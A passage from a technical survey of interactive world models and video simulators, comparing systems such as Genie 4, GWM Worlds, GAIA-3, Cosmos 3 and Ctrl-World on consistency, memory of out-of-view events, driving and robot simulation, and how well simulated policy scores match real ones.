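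*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding a symbolic state, a table that lists each monster, projectile and item with its position, size and speed. One network updates the table and a 3D map of *Doom*. A separate network draws the picture, which never feeds back into the state. After one simulated minute, an earlier model that stored only images was slightly closer to the real game (a perceptual error of 0.38, against 0.41 for PlayGen2). The earlier model's error was 0.69 after five minutes, while PlayGen2's was only 0.44 after ten.

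PlayGen2 uses a network to predict its state, so errors in that state can still compound. Over ten minutes, 5–7% of the player's collisions and landings ended with the player deep inside a wall or floor. Training required 500 hours of the game's internal data, and the model produces a 160 by 120 pixel picture at about five frames per second on a laptop.

Other systems use ordinary code to track the state of the world. In the Zing Team's *Zing-1.0* (2026), a game engine applies the rules and draws a plain version of the scene, and a video model makes it look realistic. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same design in Matrix-Game 4.0 and several other systems. *AgentGarten* (2026) explains that this design prevents one kind of compounding error because the engine never uses the generated images, so an error in them can't change where anything is. Colours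 and materials can still drift if only the video history determines them.

Zing-1.0 reaches about 24 frames per second at 832 by 480 pixels, using three data-centre GPUs. However, a coding agent, or sometimes a person, has to write each world and its rules. Because this code determines what happens next, these systems avoid the problem of learning an environment's rules. Zing-1.0 also lets players change the scene with a text prompt, but this alters only the picture, not the engine's state. If a player asked for a bridge to collapse, the engine could still let characters walk across it.

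### What happens out of view

A model can redraw an empty room correctly using only a memory of how it looked. If a bath is filling while the camera is turned away, the model must also predict how full the bath should be when the camera returns.

Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, tested whether processes in generated videos continue while unseen, using 225 tasks such as pouring water or burning a match. Partway through, something blocked the view, the lights went out or the camera turned away. A video passed if the process had continued, looked physically plausible and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Only videos that followed the instructions counted.

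The best models were two ordinary video generators, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, which succeeded only 8.7% and 8.1% of the time. All four models with camera controls, including Genie 3 and LingBot-World, scored 0%, mostly because the process stopped when the camera turned away. In a further comparison, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro succeeded an average of 46% of the time with the process in full view and 12% with it hidden. They could often generate the process itself, so hiding it caused much of the failure.

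Better visual memory can make this worse. Ma and colleagues found that VMem, a model with a dedicated memory, reproduced the first view accurately but did not advance the process. They suspect that training data is partly responsible, because many videos with complex camera movement show otherwise static scenes. The renderings used to train LingBot-World to return to places may therefore also have trained it to keep those places unchanged between visits.

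They doubt that more videos of hidden processes would be enough, and call for new model designs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, offer some evidence that data helps. They made 1.5 million synthetic videos that test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, and a model trained on them did best in its category. Knowing that a hidden object still exists is easier than predicting how a hidden process will develop. *MemoBench* (2026), which tests the harder skill with a camera that pans away and back, found that none of ten models could do it reliably.

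StEvo-Bench, from Ma and colleagues, and MemoBench both use an AI model to judge the videos. In StEvo-Bench, the model agreed with human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. But *World Observer* (2026) points out that such a judge can tell only whether an object's return looks natural, not whether the object is where its movement should have taken it. This is easier to check in a system with an explicit state, because a tester can read the hidden object's position directly. In PlayGen2, Zhang and colleagues found that a monster reached a stationary player within 200 steps in 55% of trials. The system updates nearby monsters whether or not they are in view, but those farther away stay frozen until the player approaches.

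## What can the interactive simulators of 2024 to 2026 do?

A general-purpose simulator generates a new world from a description or a picture, whereas GameNGen and WHAM each reproduce one game. Google DeepMind's Genie series and its main rivals are commercial systems, and most public information about them comes from the companies' own announcements, which typically contain a few numbers and a lot of selected video.

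### The published figures

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) turns a single picture into a 3D scene that a person can move through with a keyboard and mouse. In the samples, characters open doors and burst balloons, and places reappear correctly after going out of view. All the samples came from the full model. A distilled version ran in real time, but with worse pictures. Its successor, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), was announced eight months later. It starts from text and runs in real time at 720p.

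In December 2025, Runway, a company best known for video generators, announced GWM-1, a family of three separately trained models for explorable worlds, talking characters and robots. The explorable one, GWM Worlds, starts from a still scene. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) says that whatever was behind you is still there when you turn around, but gives no figure for how long this lasts. Axon's *Runway claims its GWM-1 “world models” can stay coherent for minutes* (2025) leaves open whether the claim is true. The resolution and frame rate in the table come from Data Phoenix's *Runway launches GWM-1 models for worlds simulation, robotics and avatar creation*.

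*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents the open model LingBot-World 2.0, and 一水 (2026) reports on another, Matrix-Game 4.0, in *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了*. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) is a browser demo in which the user controls only the camera. A dash in the table means the developer or the press report gives no figure.

| System | Starts from | Resolution | Frames per second | Consistency duration | Visual memory | Sound | Access |
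|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2, Dec 2024 | Image | – | Real time only at lower quality | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | Yes, length not given | No | Demonstrations only |
| Genie 3, Aug 2025 | Text | 720p | 24 | "A few minutes" | Up to 1 minute | No | Selected testers; US subscribers from Jan 2026 |
| GWM Worlds (GWM-1), Dec 2025 | Image | 720p | 24 | "Minutes", in a press report | – | – | On request |
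| LingBot-World 2.0, Jul 2026 | Image | – | Real time | One hour-long example | – | – | Open |
| ABot-World-0, Jul 2026 | Image | 720p | Up to 16 | – | – | – | Runs on one desktop graphics card |
| GWM Worlds 2, Sep 2026 | Image and text | 720p | 24 | No preset length | Recent frames only, length not given | Yes, with speech | On request |
| Matrix-Game 4.0, Oct 2026 | Text, turned into game code | 480p | 60 | – | Game engine stores the state | – | Open |
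| Genie 4, Oct 2026 | Text or image | – | Real time | 1 or 2 minutes | – | Yes, with speech | Some subscribers and API users |
| Frameboy, Nov 2026 | One or a few images | – | Up to 15 | – | – | – | Public demo |

Simulators with similar frame rates can have very different delays. *ABot-World-0* reports that, on an RTX 5090 graphics card, 1.2 seconds pass between an action and the first frame that responds to it. Matrix-Game 4.0 takes less than 0.15 seconds on the same card. But Matrix-Game, like Zing-1.0, leaves the rules to a game engine. For example, the game's code specifies that a player's shield must run out before hits reduce health.

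Systems also differ in whether users control them with key presses, a camera path or typed instructions. To compare them, *WorldRoamBench* (2026) gives every model a starting image and a sequence of commands drawn from eight keys and "idle". This allows a fair comparison of walking and looking around, but it leaves out typed events, where the newest commercial systems offer the most.

### Genie 4

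Google released Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. The user starts a session with a description or an image, then moves with the keyboard and mouse and types further instructions while the world is running. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes one user's session at a Victorian tea table with a mouse in a suit. The user typed instructions for a porcupine to walk past and for the mouse to grow wings and take off. The mouse flew up and landed on a coffee cup, and a row of porcupines walked by behind it.

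gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) lists typed changes as one of four improvements over Genie 3. In fact Genie 3 could already change the weather or add a character on request. Google left the feature out when it first opened the model to subscribers.

Sound is a bigger change. Genie 4 generates background noise, music and speech, and its characters can talk to the user or to each other. Hang Qi, a DeepMind engineer quoted by Huxiu (虎嗅网), says a single model predicts sound and picture together. That should help keep the sound of a footstep in time with the picture, although Google still lists audio accuracy as a weakness.

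At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Genie researchers said the current model could not produce ambient sound, moving people or 4K resolution, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. Five months later, Genie 4 had ambient sound and moving people. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) had presented a model with live audio and spoken lines almost eight weeks before Genie 4.

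Google also added a planner to Genie 4. A model that generates plausible frames may still get the order of events wrong. If a stove catches fire, there should be smoke, then the sprinklers should come on, and people should react. Genie 4 relies partly on Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose AI models, to get such sequences right. According to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), Gemini breaks the user's request into smaller steps and monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it. If the user asks for something unplanned, Gemini changes the remaining steps. Another model, Gemini Omni, helps make appearance and behavior realistic.

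The planner makes it harder to tell what the world model has learned. If the sprinklers come on after a simulated fire, Genie 4 may have predicted this from its training on video, or Gemini may have supplied it as an instruction. The planner also handles less detail than the engine in Matrix-Game 4.0. Google describes the planner as planning and checking events, not as storing the position of every object. It probably can't direct individual frames either, since Runway points out that even models that interpret images can't react within the tens of milliseconds that a frame lasts.

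Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's web page, lists six limitations. Four of them were already in the Genie 3 announcement:

- Genie 4 has trouble with several independent characters interacting.
- It can't reproduce real places exactly.
- It often produces legible writing only if the words were in the description.
- It supports only short sessions.

The two additions to the list of limitations are audio accuracy and objects or details that change over time. These changes are more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits and when the user moves around, so they affect most of what people would want to do in a generated world. The list no longer includes one of Genie 3's limitations, the narrow range of actions available to an agent.

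### A few minutes, one minute or two?

Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit". That would make Genie 3's limit one minute, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter had announced that Genie 3 stayed consistent for "a few minutes".

Project Genie, the web app that opened Genie 3 to US subscribers in January 2026, limited each generated world to 60 seconds (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). This was a limit of the app, and Genie 3 itself could continue for several minutes, according to its developers. Google didn't explain the cap, but cost is one likely reason, because each session uses processors in a data centre.

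虎嗅网, citing The Verge, more carefully describes two minutes as twice the figure for the trial version of Genie 3. gen-ai.news describes two minutes as the maximum length of an experience. So the doubling is a change in how long Google lets people play, not evidence that a Genie 4 world stays consistent for twice as long as a Genie 3 world. Nobody has published a test of the two models on the same scenes.

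Google DeepMind's page gives "around a minute of continuous interaction" for Genie 4, while the press reports two minutes. The model may be able to run for two minutes but be limited to one for subscribers, or two minutes may be a best case. The published information doesn't explain the difference.

The few minutes of consistency and one minute of visual memory reported for Genie 3 describe the model itself. The two figures are compatible because a world can look right for several minutes if the user never returns to a place last seen more than a minute ago. In *Create your own worlds*, a later page about Genie 3, Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that the one-minute memory also covers changes caused by specific interactions. These are all the developers' own estimates. Parker-Holder and Fruchter illustrate the memory with trees beside a temple that look the same over 40 seconds, but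 they don't report how many worlds they tried or what they counted as a failure.

Genie 2's reported duration depends on whether a source gives the best case or the typical one. Its developers reported "up to a minute", with most examples lasting 10 to 20 seconds. When Genie 3 came out, BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds* put Genie 2 at less than 20 seconds. The improvement from Genie 2 to Genie 3 looks at least three times as large when measured from BGR's figure instead of a minute.

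Other developers set no limit on how long a simulation can run. This is little evidence of consistency, because an autoregressive model can always generate another frame, however bad. The model in *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) can run indefinitely, but the paper recommends the first minute as the best part.

The hour-long rollout of LingBot-World 2.0 is also hard to interpret because it is a single example that the developers chose. At the rate of decline WorldProbe measured for this model, its score for picture content would fall from 10 to 0 in about 11 minutes. Either the decline levels off, which WorldProbe couldn't detect because its rollouts lasted at most three minutes, or the hour-long example is unusually good.

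GWM Worlds 2 has no preset length either, but it generates each frame from only a sliding window of recent frames, the first frame and a written description of the world. Once a street has dropped out of the window, only the first frame and the description can help to restore it. Runway acknowledges that long-term memory is imperfect, and that when a player turns around in the live demo, the model has to generate new details for what comes into view. For some of the videos in its announcement, Runway's researchers wrote the actions in advance, which a person playing live wouldn't do. This gives better pictures because the text can describe what the camera is about to show.

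### What outside testers found

Stanford and USC's Starling Lab tried Project Genie a few days after its release, starting from a 1930s Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers. In the lab's *World Model News* (2026), the tester reports that the scene was coherent for about 30 seconds, after which textures softened and shapes became less definite. The tester also found the early part realistic enough for a casual viewer to mistake it for a real place. If this test is typical, scenes stopped being convincing before the 60-second cap. But it is one person's impression of one scene, and a less attentive viewer might have found the whole minute consistent.

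Genie 3 never passed the more systematic test by Ma and colleagues of what happens out of view.

For Genie 4, the most specific outside evidence so far comes from people who examined Google's own videos. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected observations from the discussion site Hacker News. Viewers noticed a castle tower that changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a second castle that appeared as the camera moved. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who had started without a helmet was later wearing one. (The published prompt asks for a helmet on the passenger but not on the driver, so it would help to know which rider this was.)

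Ordinary sessions probably contain at least as many such changes as these clips, because Google chose the clips and says it shortened them. These observations are not enough to calculate an error rate.

### Agents with goals

DeepMind has also put its agent SIMA into the generated worlds. SIMA follows written instructions in 3D games, using the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person. In a Genie 2 world with two cabins, the researchers told SIMA to open the red door in one run and the blue door in another. They also tested the world itself by telling SIMA to walk behind a house.

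Parker-Holder and Fruchter generated a set of worlds with Genie 3 and gave the SIMA agent several goals in each. SIMA received the goal and sent movement commands to Genie 3, which received only the commands. If Genie 3 had also received the goal, it could have generated a video in which SIMA succeeded regardless of what it did, much as GameNGen could produce an enemy because the player was shooting.

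The test shows that an agent developed elsewhere can navigate using the images Genie 3 generates, and that the worlds last long enough for it to carry out a sequence of actions. DeepMind presented the test as a check of whether such worlds would suit future training. The researchers did not test whether SIMA could learn something in these worlds and use it outside them. They also gave no success rate, though one would have been hard to interpret because either the agent or the world could cause a failure. For example, even a perfect agent would fail to reach a door that turned into a window as it approached.

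Runway reports success counts for a smaller test. It placed a simulated humanoid robot in front of a red flag and a blue flag, and an agent could move the robot forward, backward, left or right. The agent reached each flag on its first try, then reached red followed by blue in a third run. Three successes on such an easy task show little more than that the controls work.

Unlike the SIMA test, Google's robot demonstration for Genie 4 gives the simulator the plan. A model called Gemini 4 Argon writes detailed steps for a humanoid robot to play checkers, and Genie 4 receives them as text captions while it generates the video. Because the captions describe what should happen, a successful move in the video doesn't show that any particular motor commands would have moved the piece.

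## How are real roads, places and robot workspaces simulated?

A simulation of a real street or workbench can be inaccurate, unlike a castle that Genie 4 invents, which has no real counterpart. Engineers use simulations of actual places to decide whether software is ready for a real car or robot. If the simulated car stops in time where the real one would have hit a van, a dangerous fault may reach the road. Engineers will also waste time on faults that don't exist if the simulation contains crashes that would never happen.

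The simulation also has to start from the real situation. A recording can supply the first images, but it won't show a cyclist hidden behind a van or how full a cup is, so the model has to estimate these details.

Most cars and robots have several sensors, and a simulator has to generate readings for them that agree. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with **lidar**, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. If the generated image shows a lorry 20 metres ahead but the generated lidar data shows an empty road, the driving software gets a contradiction it would rarely meet in reality. Engineers then learn little from its reaction about how it would drive on a real road.

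### Wayve's GAIA models

Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, treated driving as a sequence for a network to continue. They work at Wayve, a British self-driving company. For each moment the sequence contains 32 text codes, 576 image codes, and two numbers for the car's speed and the curvature of its path. The network predicts the image codes one at a time:

$$p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{<t},\; z_{t,<i},\; c_{\le t},\; a_{<t})$$

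Each code $z_{t,i}$ depends on all earlier images, the codes already chosen for the current image, the text $c$ so far and the earlier actions $a$. An engineer steers the simulated car by supplying the future speeds and curvatures.

At the cameras' 25 frames per second, the sequence would grow by 15,250 entries every second, so Hu and colleagues had the world model predict only 6.25 frames, or about 3,800 entries, per second. A separate diffusion model turns the codes into video and fills in the missing frames. It processes several frames together because frames decoded one by one don't fit together smoothly.

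Hu and colleagues trained the model on 4,700 hours of driving in London, about 420 million images. Most of it was ordinary driving, so they made unusual places, weather, steering and speeds more frequent in training. A condition 100 times as common as another in the recordings was only about 10 times as common in training.

GAIA-1 could simulate the car leaving the road, although it was trained on recordings of normal driving. This suggests that it had learned something about the effect of steering. But Hu and colleagues showed such abilities in example videos, and did not test whether GAIA-1 improved any driving software.

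*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a successor that simultaneously generates several camera views of British, American and German roads and keeps them consistent with each other. Engineers can separately set the car's movement, the other road users, the conditions and the road layout.

Precise control matters because the most important events are rare. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the US, and 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree. That works out to one tree collision about every 840 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Even if its cars crashed as often as human drivers do, it would probably have no recording of one of them hitting a tree.

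Wayve released GAIA-3 in December 2025, mainly for testing driving software. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. It can turn an ordinary scene into a dangerous one, or show the same scene as the cameras of a different vehicle would record it. In *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, James (2025) reports Wayve's claims that simulated tests closely match results on the road and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. James gives no figure for how closely the results match. The lower rejection rate saves work, but a video that is good enough to use can still show the wrong outcome. Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such models are suitable for safety evaluation, with UK government funding.

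### The Waymo World Model

Waymo started from Genie 3 instead of training a model only on its own drives. Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of video, including things Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. In the published examples, the car meets a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

Engineers can control the simulation by changing what the car does, rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or typing a description of the weather or the whole scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. Such a video has no lidar data, so the model has to infer distances from the pictures.

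One use of driving simulators is to ask what would have happened if the car had acted differently, for example by driving on instead of giving way. An older method, 3D Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a recorded scene from many small, soft blobs of colour. It works well close to the original route but breaks down farther away, where the cameras recorded too little. The Waymo World Model fills in what the cameras missed, but those parts of the scene are guesses. The other driver's behaviour is also a guess, and it mostly determines whether driving on would have been safe.

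Waymo's announcement shows what the model can generate but reports no measured benefit. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that it contains no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo could test the model by starting simulations from its recordings of real near misses and publishing how often the simulated outcome matches the real one. A simulated encounter with an elephant would be harder to check, because there is probably no lidar recording of a Waymo car meeting a real one.

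Stanford HAI, an AI institute, concludes in a policy brief that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is suitable for safety-critical use.

### Realistic pictures of planned traffic

A conventional program can control the other traffic so that engineers don't have to guess how it will behave. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes OmniDreams, which generates sensor data inside the driving simulator AlpaSim. AlpaSim handles the traffic and the physics, so OmniDreams only has to make the scene look real. Zing-1.0 similarly divides the work between a game engine and a video model.

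NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a test of this kind of rendering. Cosmos 3 is a family of models for robots and vehicles, in sizes called Nano and Super. The input is a plain animation with lane lines, traffic lights and coloured boxes for the road users, and the model has to turn it into realistic video. NVIDIA compared the results with those of its earlier Cosmos-Transfer2.5 on 486 driving clips:

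| | Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | Cosmos 3 Nano | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift from the planned route per metre (lower is better) | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Match of moving objects | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Match of static objects | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| People's rating of realism (1 to 3) | 2.59 | 2.82 | 2.86 |
| People's rating of lanes and layout (1 to 3) | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.45 |

The new models' videos look clearly more realistic and follow the route better, but the layout of the street has hardly improved. On the last scale, 3 means lanes and objects are mostly in the right place, and 2 means a few lanes are missing. Driving software needs an accurate layout as well as realism, because it has to know where the lane is.

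### Starting from a real place

In May 2026, Google connected Genie 3 to Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Users pick a place in the US, optionally choose a style such as "Stone Age", and describe a character. Genie then generates a world that begins at that place (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*).

The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model* puts the Street View collection at 280 billion images and describes the result as simulations of real locations. But Google says only that the starting location is tied to the imagery, and doesn't promise that a user who walks around the corner will find the shop that is really there. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* found soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in an early user's videos.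 Google still lists inexact reproduction of real places as a limitation of the later Genie 4.

Google also wants robots and AI agents to practise in these worlds. Many realistic starting points could help an agent learn to handle streets in general, even if what lies around the next corner is made up, but a delivery robot couldn't use these worlds to rehearse a particular route.

World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, can use more than one photograph of a place. It takes text, images, video and 3D data as input. It gives each input image a position in 3D space and generates new views by diffusion from all the images together. A user can specify the exact camera path and get up to a minute of video at 1440p.

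One of the company's examples shows how adding photographs makes the result more accurate. Atlas generates an aerial view from a single picture of a garden. The garden is accurate, but everything around it is invented. A second photograph adds the cottage next door, but the house to the left is still invented. With a third, the whole scene is accurate. Atlas also used between two and 25 ground-level photographs of Stanford University's Main Quad to generate flights high above the campus.

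World Labs reports that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas outperforms the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction. The reconstruction's accuracy also depends on what the photographs show. Ground-level photographs leave out the tops of most roofs, so Atlas must have generated part of the view from above without photographic evidence. An engineer planning a drone flight would need to know which parts are based on the photographs, though a film-maker wouldn't mind.

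Atlas mainly predicts what a camera would see, not what would happen if someone pushed a chair. It can also output explicit 3D geometry, and World Labs suggests using it to build robot simulations from real scenes. A physics engine could then calculate what happens to the chair, if the geometry is accurate enough.

### Planning a robot's movements from a goal picture

A robot can use a world model to choose its movements without generating any pictures. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, released in 2025, first learned to encode images by training on more than a million hours of internet video. It then learned the effects of a robot arm's actions from about 62 hours of recordings.

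To give the robot a task, someone supplies a picture of the desired result, such as the gripper around a cup. The encoder turns this picture into an embedding $z_{\text{goal}}$ and the current camera image into another. The program then tries out sequences of actions and calculates how far each one's predicted end is from the goal:

$$\text{cost}(a_{1:H}) = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

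where $\hat z_{t+H}$ is the predicted embedding after $H$ actions and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program draws hundreds of sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few with the lowest cost, centres a narrower bell curve on them and draws again. After several rounds the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

For example, suppose the cup is 12 cm to the right of the gripper. The first round tries movements in all directions, and those that score best are perhaps 9, 13 and 14 cm to the right, so the next round searches around 12 cm. The program relies on the embeddings becoming more alike as the gripper approaches the cup, and never measures the distance in centimetres.

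To move a cup to a shelf, a robot arm must first reach down and grasp it, which may not make the scene look any more like a picture of the cup on the shelf. Meta's researchers therefore gave the system extra pictures of the intermediate stages. They reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. The system is also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to work out from the image alone which way is left.

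### One network for video and actions

NVIDIA introduced Cosmos in January 2025 as a set of video models that developers could adapt to their own machines. An early version was the slow, pixel-generating planner that the introduction compared with V-JEPA 2-AC. Later versions had separate models for predicting video, turning plain animations into realistic video and answering questions about a scene.

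Cosmos 3 combines these tasks in one network, which also handles sound and actions. One set of parameters processes language and interprets images, and another generates the rest by diffusion. The Nano version has 16 billion parameters, and the Super version has 64 billion.

The same network can do different jobs depending on which part of the input is noise. If it gets the actions and denoises the video, it works as a world model. If it gets the video and denoises the actions, it infers what the machine did, which is useful for labelling recordings. If both are noise, it generates a plan together with a video of the expected result.

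Cars, robot arms and human hands have different controls, so NVIDIA describes all their actions by the resulting movement. A car's action is how far it moved and turned. A robot's action also includes how its gripper moved and how far the gripper is open. Each kind of machine has its own small input and output layers, which connect these descriptions to the shared network.

NVIDIA tested how well the models predict 16 frames, about one second, of real robot video. The table gives the PSNR, where higher is better:

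| Model | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Ctrl-World, an earlier robot world model | 22.99 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, without the mixed action training | 23.24 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, without the mixed action training | 22.69 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, with it | 25.52 |
| Cosmos 3 Super, with it | 26.04 |

All four Cosmos versions also trained on recordings from this type of robot. "Mixed action training" was an earlier stage that used data from cameras, cars, people and several robots, and most of the improvement comes from it. Without it, the larger model was slightly worse than the smaller one. One second is too short for much error to compound, so these scores don't show how well Cosmos 3 would simulate a whole task.

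NVIDIA also turned Nano into a robot policy. It completed 39.7% of the tasks in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, when the instructions were specific. The best competing policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 28.1%, and a version of Nano without the mixed action training completed 30.2%. At the end of May 2026, Nano's policy was also first on the leaderboard of RoboArena, where people compare pairs of policies on real robots in many places. Its lead there was less certain, because it was 85 points ahead with a standard deviation of 122 after only 20 comparisons.

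### Testing robot policies without the robot

Each real trial of a robot policy requires a robot, a person to supervise it and time to reset the scene. Comparing policies takes hundreds of trials. A world model could replace most of these trials if it predicted which ones would succeed.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built Ctrl-World, a simulator for this purpose, from the video generator Stable Video Diffusion. They trained it on DROID, a public collection of about 95,000 recordings of one type of robot arm. About 19,000 of these recordings show failed attempts, which the model needs in its training data to predict failure.

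Ctrl-World jointly predicts the views from a robot's two fixed cameras and its wrist camera. A fixed camera often can't show whether the fingers are touching an object, and earlier models that predicted only a fixed view sometimes made an object jump into the gripper without contact. Joint prediction raised the PSNR of the fixed view from 21.3 to 23.6 and the wrist view from 15.9 to 19.2. The wrist view also changes completely as the arm moves, so Ctrl-World labels past frames with the arm's position and can refer back to them when the arm returns.

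In Ctrl-World, a policy chooses about a second of movement at a time and then responds to the three generated images. Guo and colleagues tested three policies on tasks such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. The simulation predicted well whether a policy would follow the instruction, for instance by reaching for the right object, but it underestimated how often the policy would then complete the task. It simulated collisions, sliding and rotation imprecisely, and policies that would have retried a failed grasp in reality sometimes didn't in the simulation.

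*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) repeated RoboArena's comparisons inside a world model. It took the first images from RoboArena's real trials, let eight policies act in the model for 30 seconds at a time, and had GPT-4o score the 4,186 resulting videos. The videos cover about 35 hours of robot operation and took 100 hours of computing on H100 processors. The policies' scores in the model had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on the real leaderboard.

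Their training method, Step Forcing, addresses a weakness of training a model on its own rollouts. Suppose a recording shows a robot closing its gripper on a cup, but in the model's rollout the gripper has drifted to one side. If the model is still trained to match the recording, it will learn that closing the gripper on empty air picks up the cup. Step Forcing lets the model's output deviate from the recording by only one denoising step, and sometimes uses noised recorded frames instead. Jeon and colleagues found that this kept long videos accurate, at 15 frames per second compared with 6 for Ctrl-World.

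The scoring also allows for the model's errors. If the object disappears from the simulation halfway through a task, pass-or-fail scoring counts this as the policy's failure. GPT-4o instead gave 0 to 5 points for progress, so the policy got credit for what it achieved before the simulation went wrong. With pass-or-fail scores, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

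### What a correlation of 0.99 means

The usual measure, the Pearson correlation, compares the real success rates $x_i$ of several policies with the simulated ones $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the simulator gives 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is wrong. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) accepts such mismatches when the aim is only to rank policies. But someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough for a hospital needs the actual success rate. RoboWorld's result doesn't provide that rate, because its scores and the leaderboard's each use their own scale.

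Ctrl-World made tasks too hard, but other simulators have tended to make them too easy. This was true of both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), and to a small degree in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026). One cause is invented success, where the real gripper misses and the simulated one picks the object up anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the effect on tasks with two robot arms. In its baseline model, the predicted success rate $y$ depended on the true rate $x$ roughly as

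$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

A policy with a true success rate of 10% appeared to succeed 18% of the time, while the estimate for a policy with a true rate of 90% was only about one percentage point too high. Extra training to follow actions faithfully removed most of this bias and cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the "true" rates came from a conventional simulator, so the result doesn't show how close the predictions are to a real robot's success rates.

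Some tests are also easier than others. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for HF-WM, a model designed to learn how attempts fail, across six policies with 90 sessions each. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions from the matching session, so the policy never had to react to a faulty generated image, unlike in RoboWorld. If the actions came from a real run, they also contain clues about what happened in it, since a robot that goes back for a second grasp has probably missed the first.

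The number of policies is small too. A correlation of 0.989 from eight policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 by the standard formula. For 0.983 from six policies, the interval is about 0.85 to 0.998, so the two results don't show which simulator is better. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.877, but with only 20 real trials per policy. A policy that succeeds half the time can easily get 8 or 12 out of 20, and this random variation lowers the correlation even if the simulator is perfect.

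A simulator may rank these policies correctly and still fail on the next one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a new policy may reach unfamiliar situations or exploit an error in the model. The frozen *Pong* models failed in this way when new policies trained in them. Testing carries less of this risk, because a finished policy isn't learning to exploit the simulator's errors. But if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best in the simulator, they will gradually select for policies that benefit from its errors.

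Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to make the robot's surroundings look like places such as a spacecraft and a mine. The simulated scores there had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, and the researchers suggest the method could test policies before robots use them in such places. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary surroundings, so the result shows that changing the background hardly altered the order of the policies in the simulation. No robot has worked in the spacecraft to confirm that order.

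### Learning from imagined successes

Guo and colleagues also used Ctrl-World to improve a policy. They chose instructions and objects that $\pi_{0.5}$ handled badly, and generated 400 rollouts for each task. A policy tends to repeat the same behavior when given the same instruction, so they varied the rollouts by rewording the instructions or starting the arm in a different position. People then picked 25 to 50 successful rollouts per task, and the policy trained on those. Its success rate on these tasks rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

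$\pi_{0.5}$ could already pick up a cloth, but it didn't always connect the word "glove" with the right object. Ctrl-World's rollouts are good enough to teach that connection, even if the cloth folds slightly unrealistically. People also removed rollouts that had obviously gone wrong. Guo and colleagues don't expect Ctrl-World to be accurate enough to improve a policy's physical skill at tasks it already understands.

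## Do the models learn physics or imitate familiar scenes?

Ctrl-World can simulate a robot folding a towel, but it gets collisions and sliding slightly wrong. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Some think video models learn an approximate physics that improves with training. Others think the models match each scene to similar training clips and fail when there are none.

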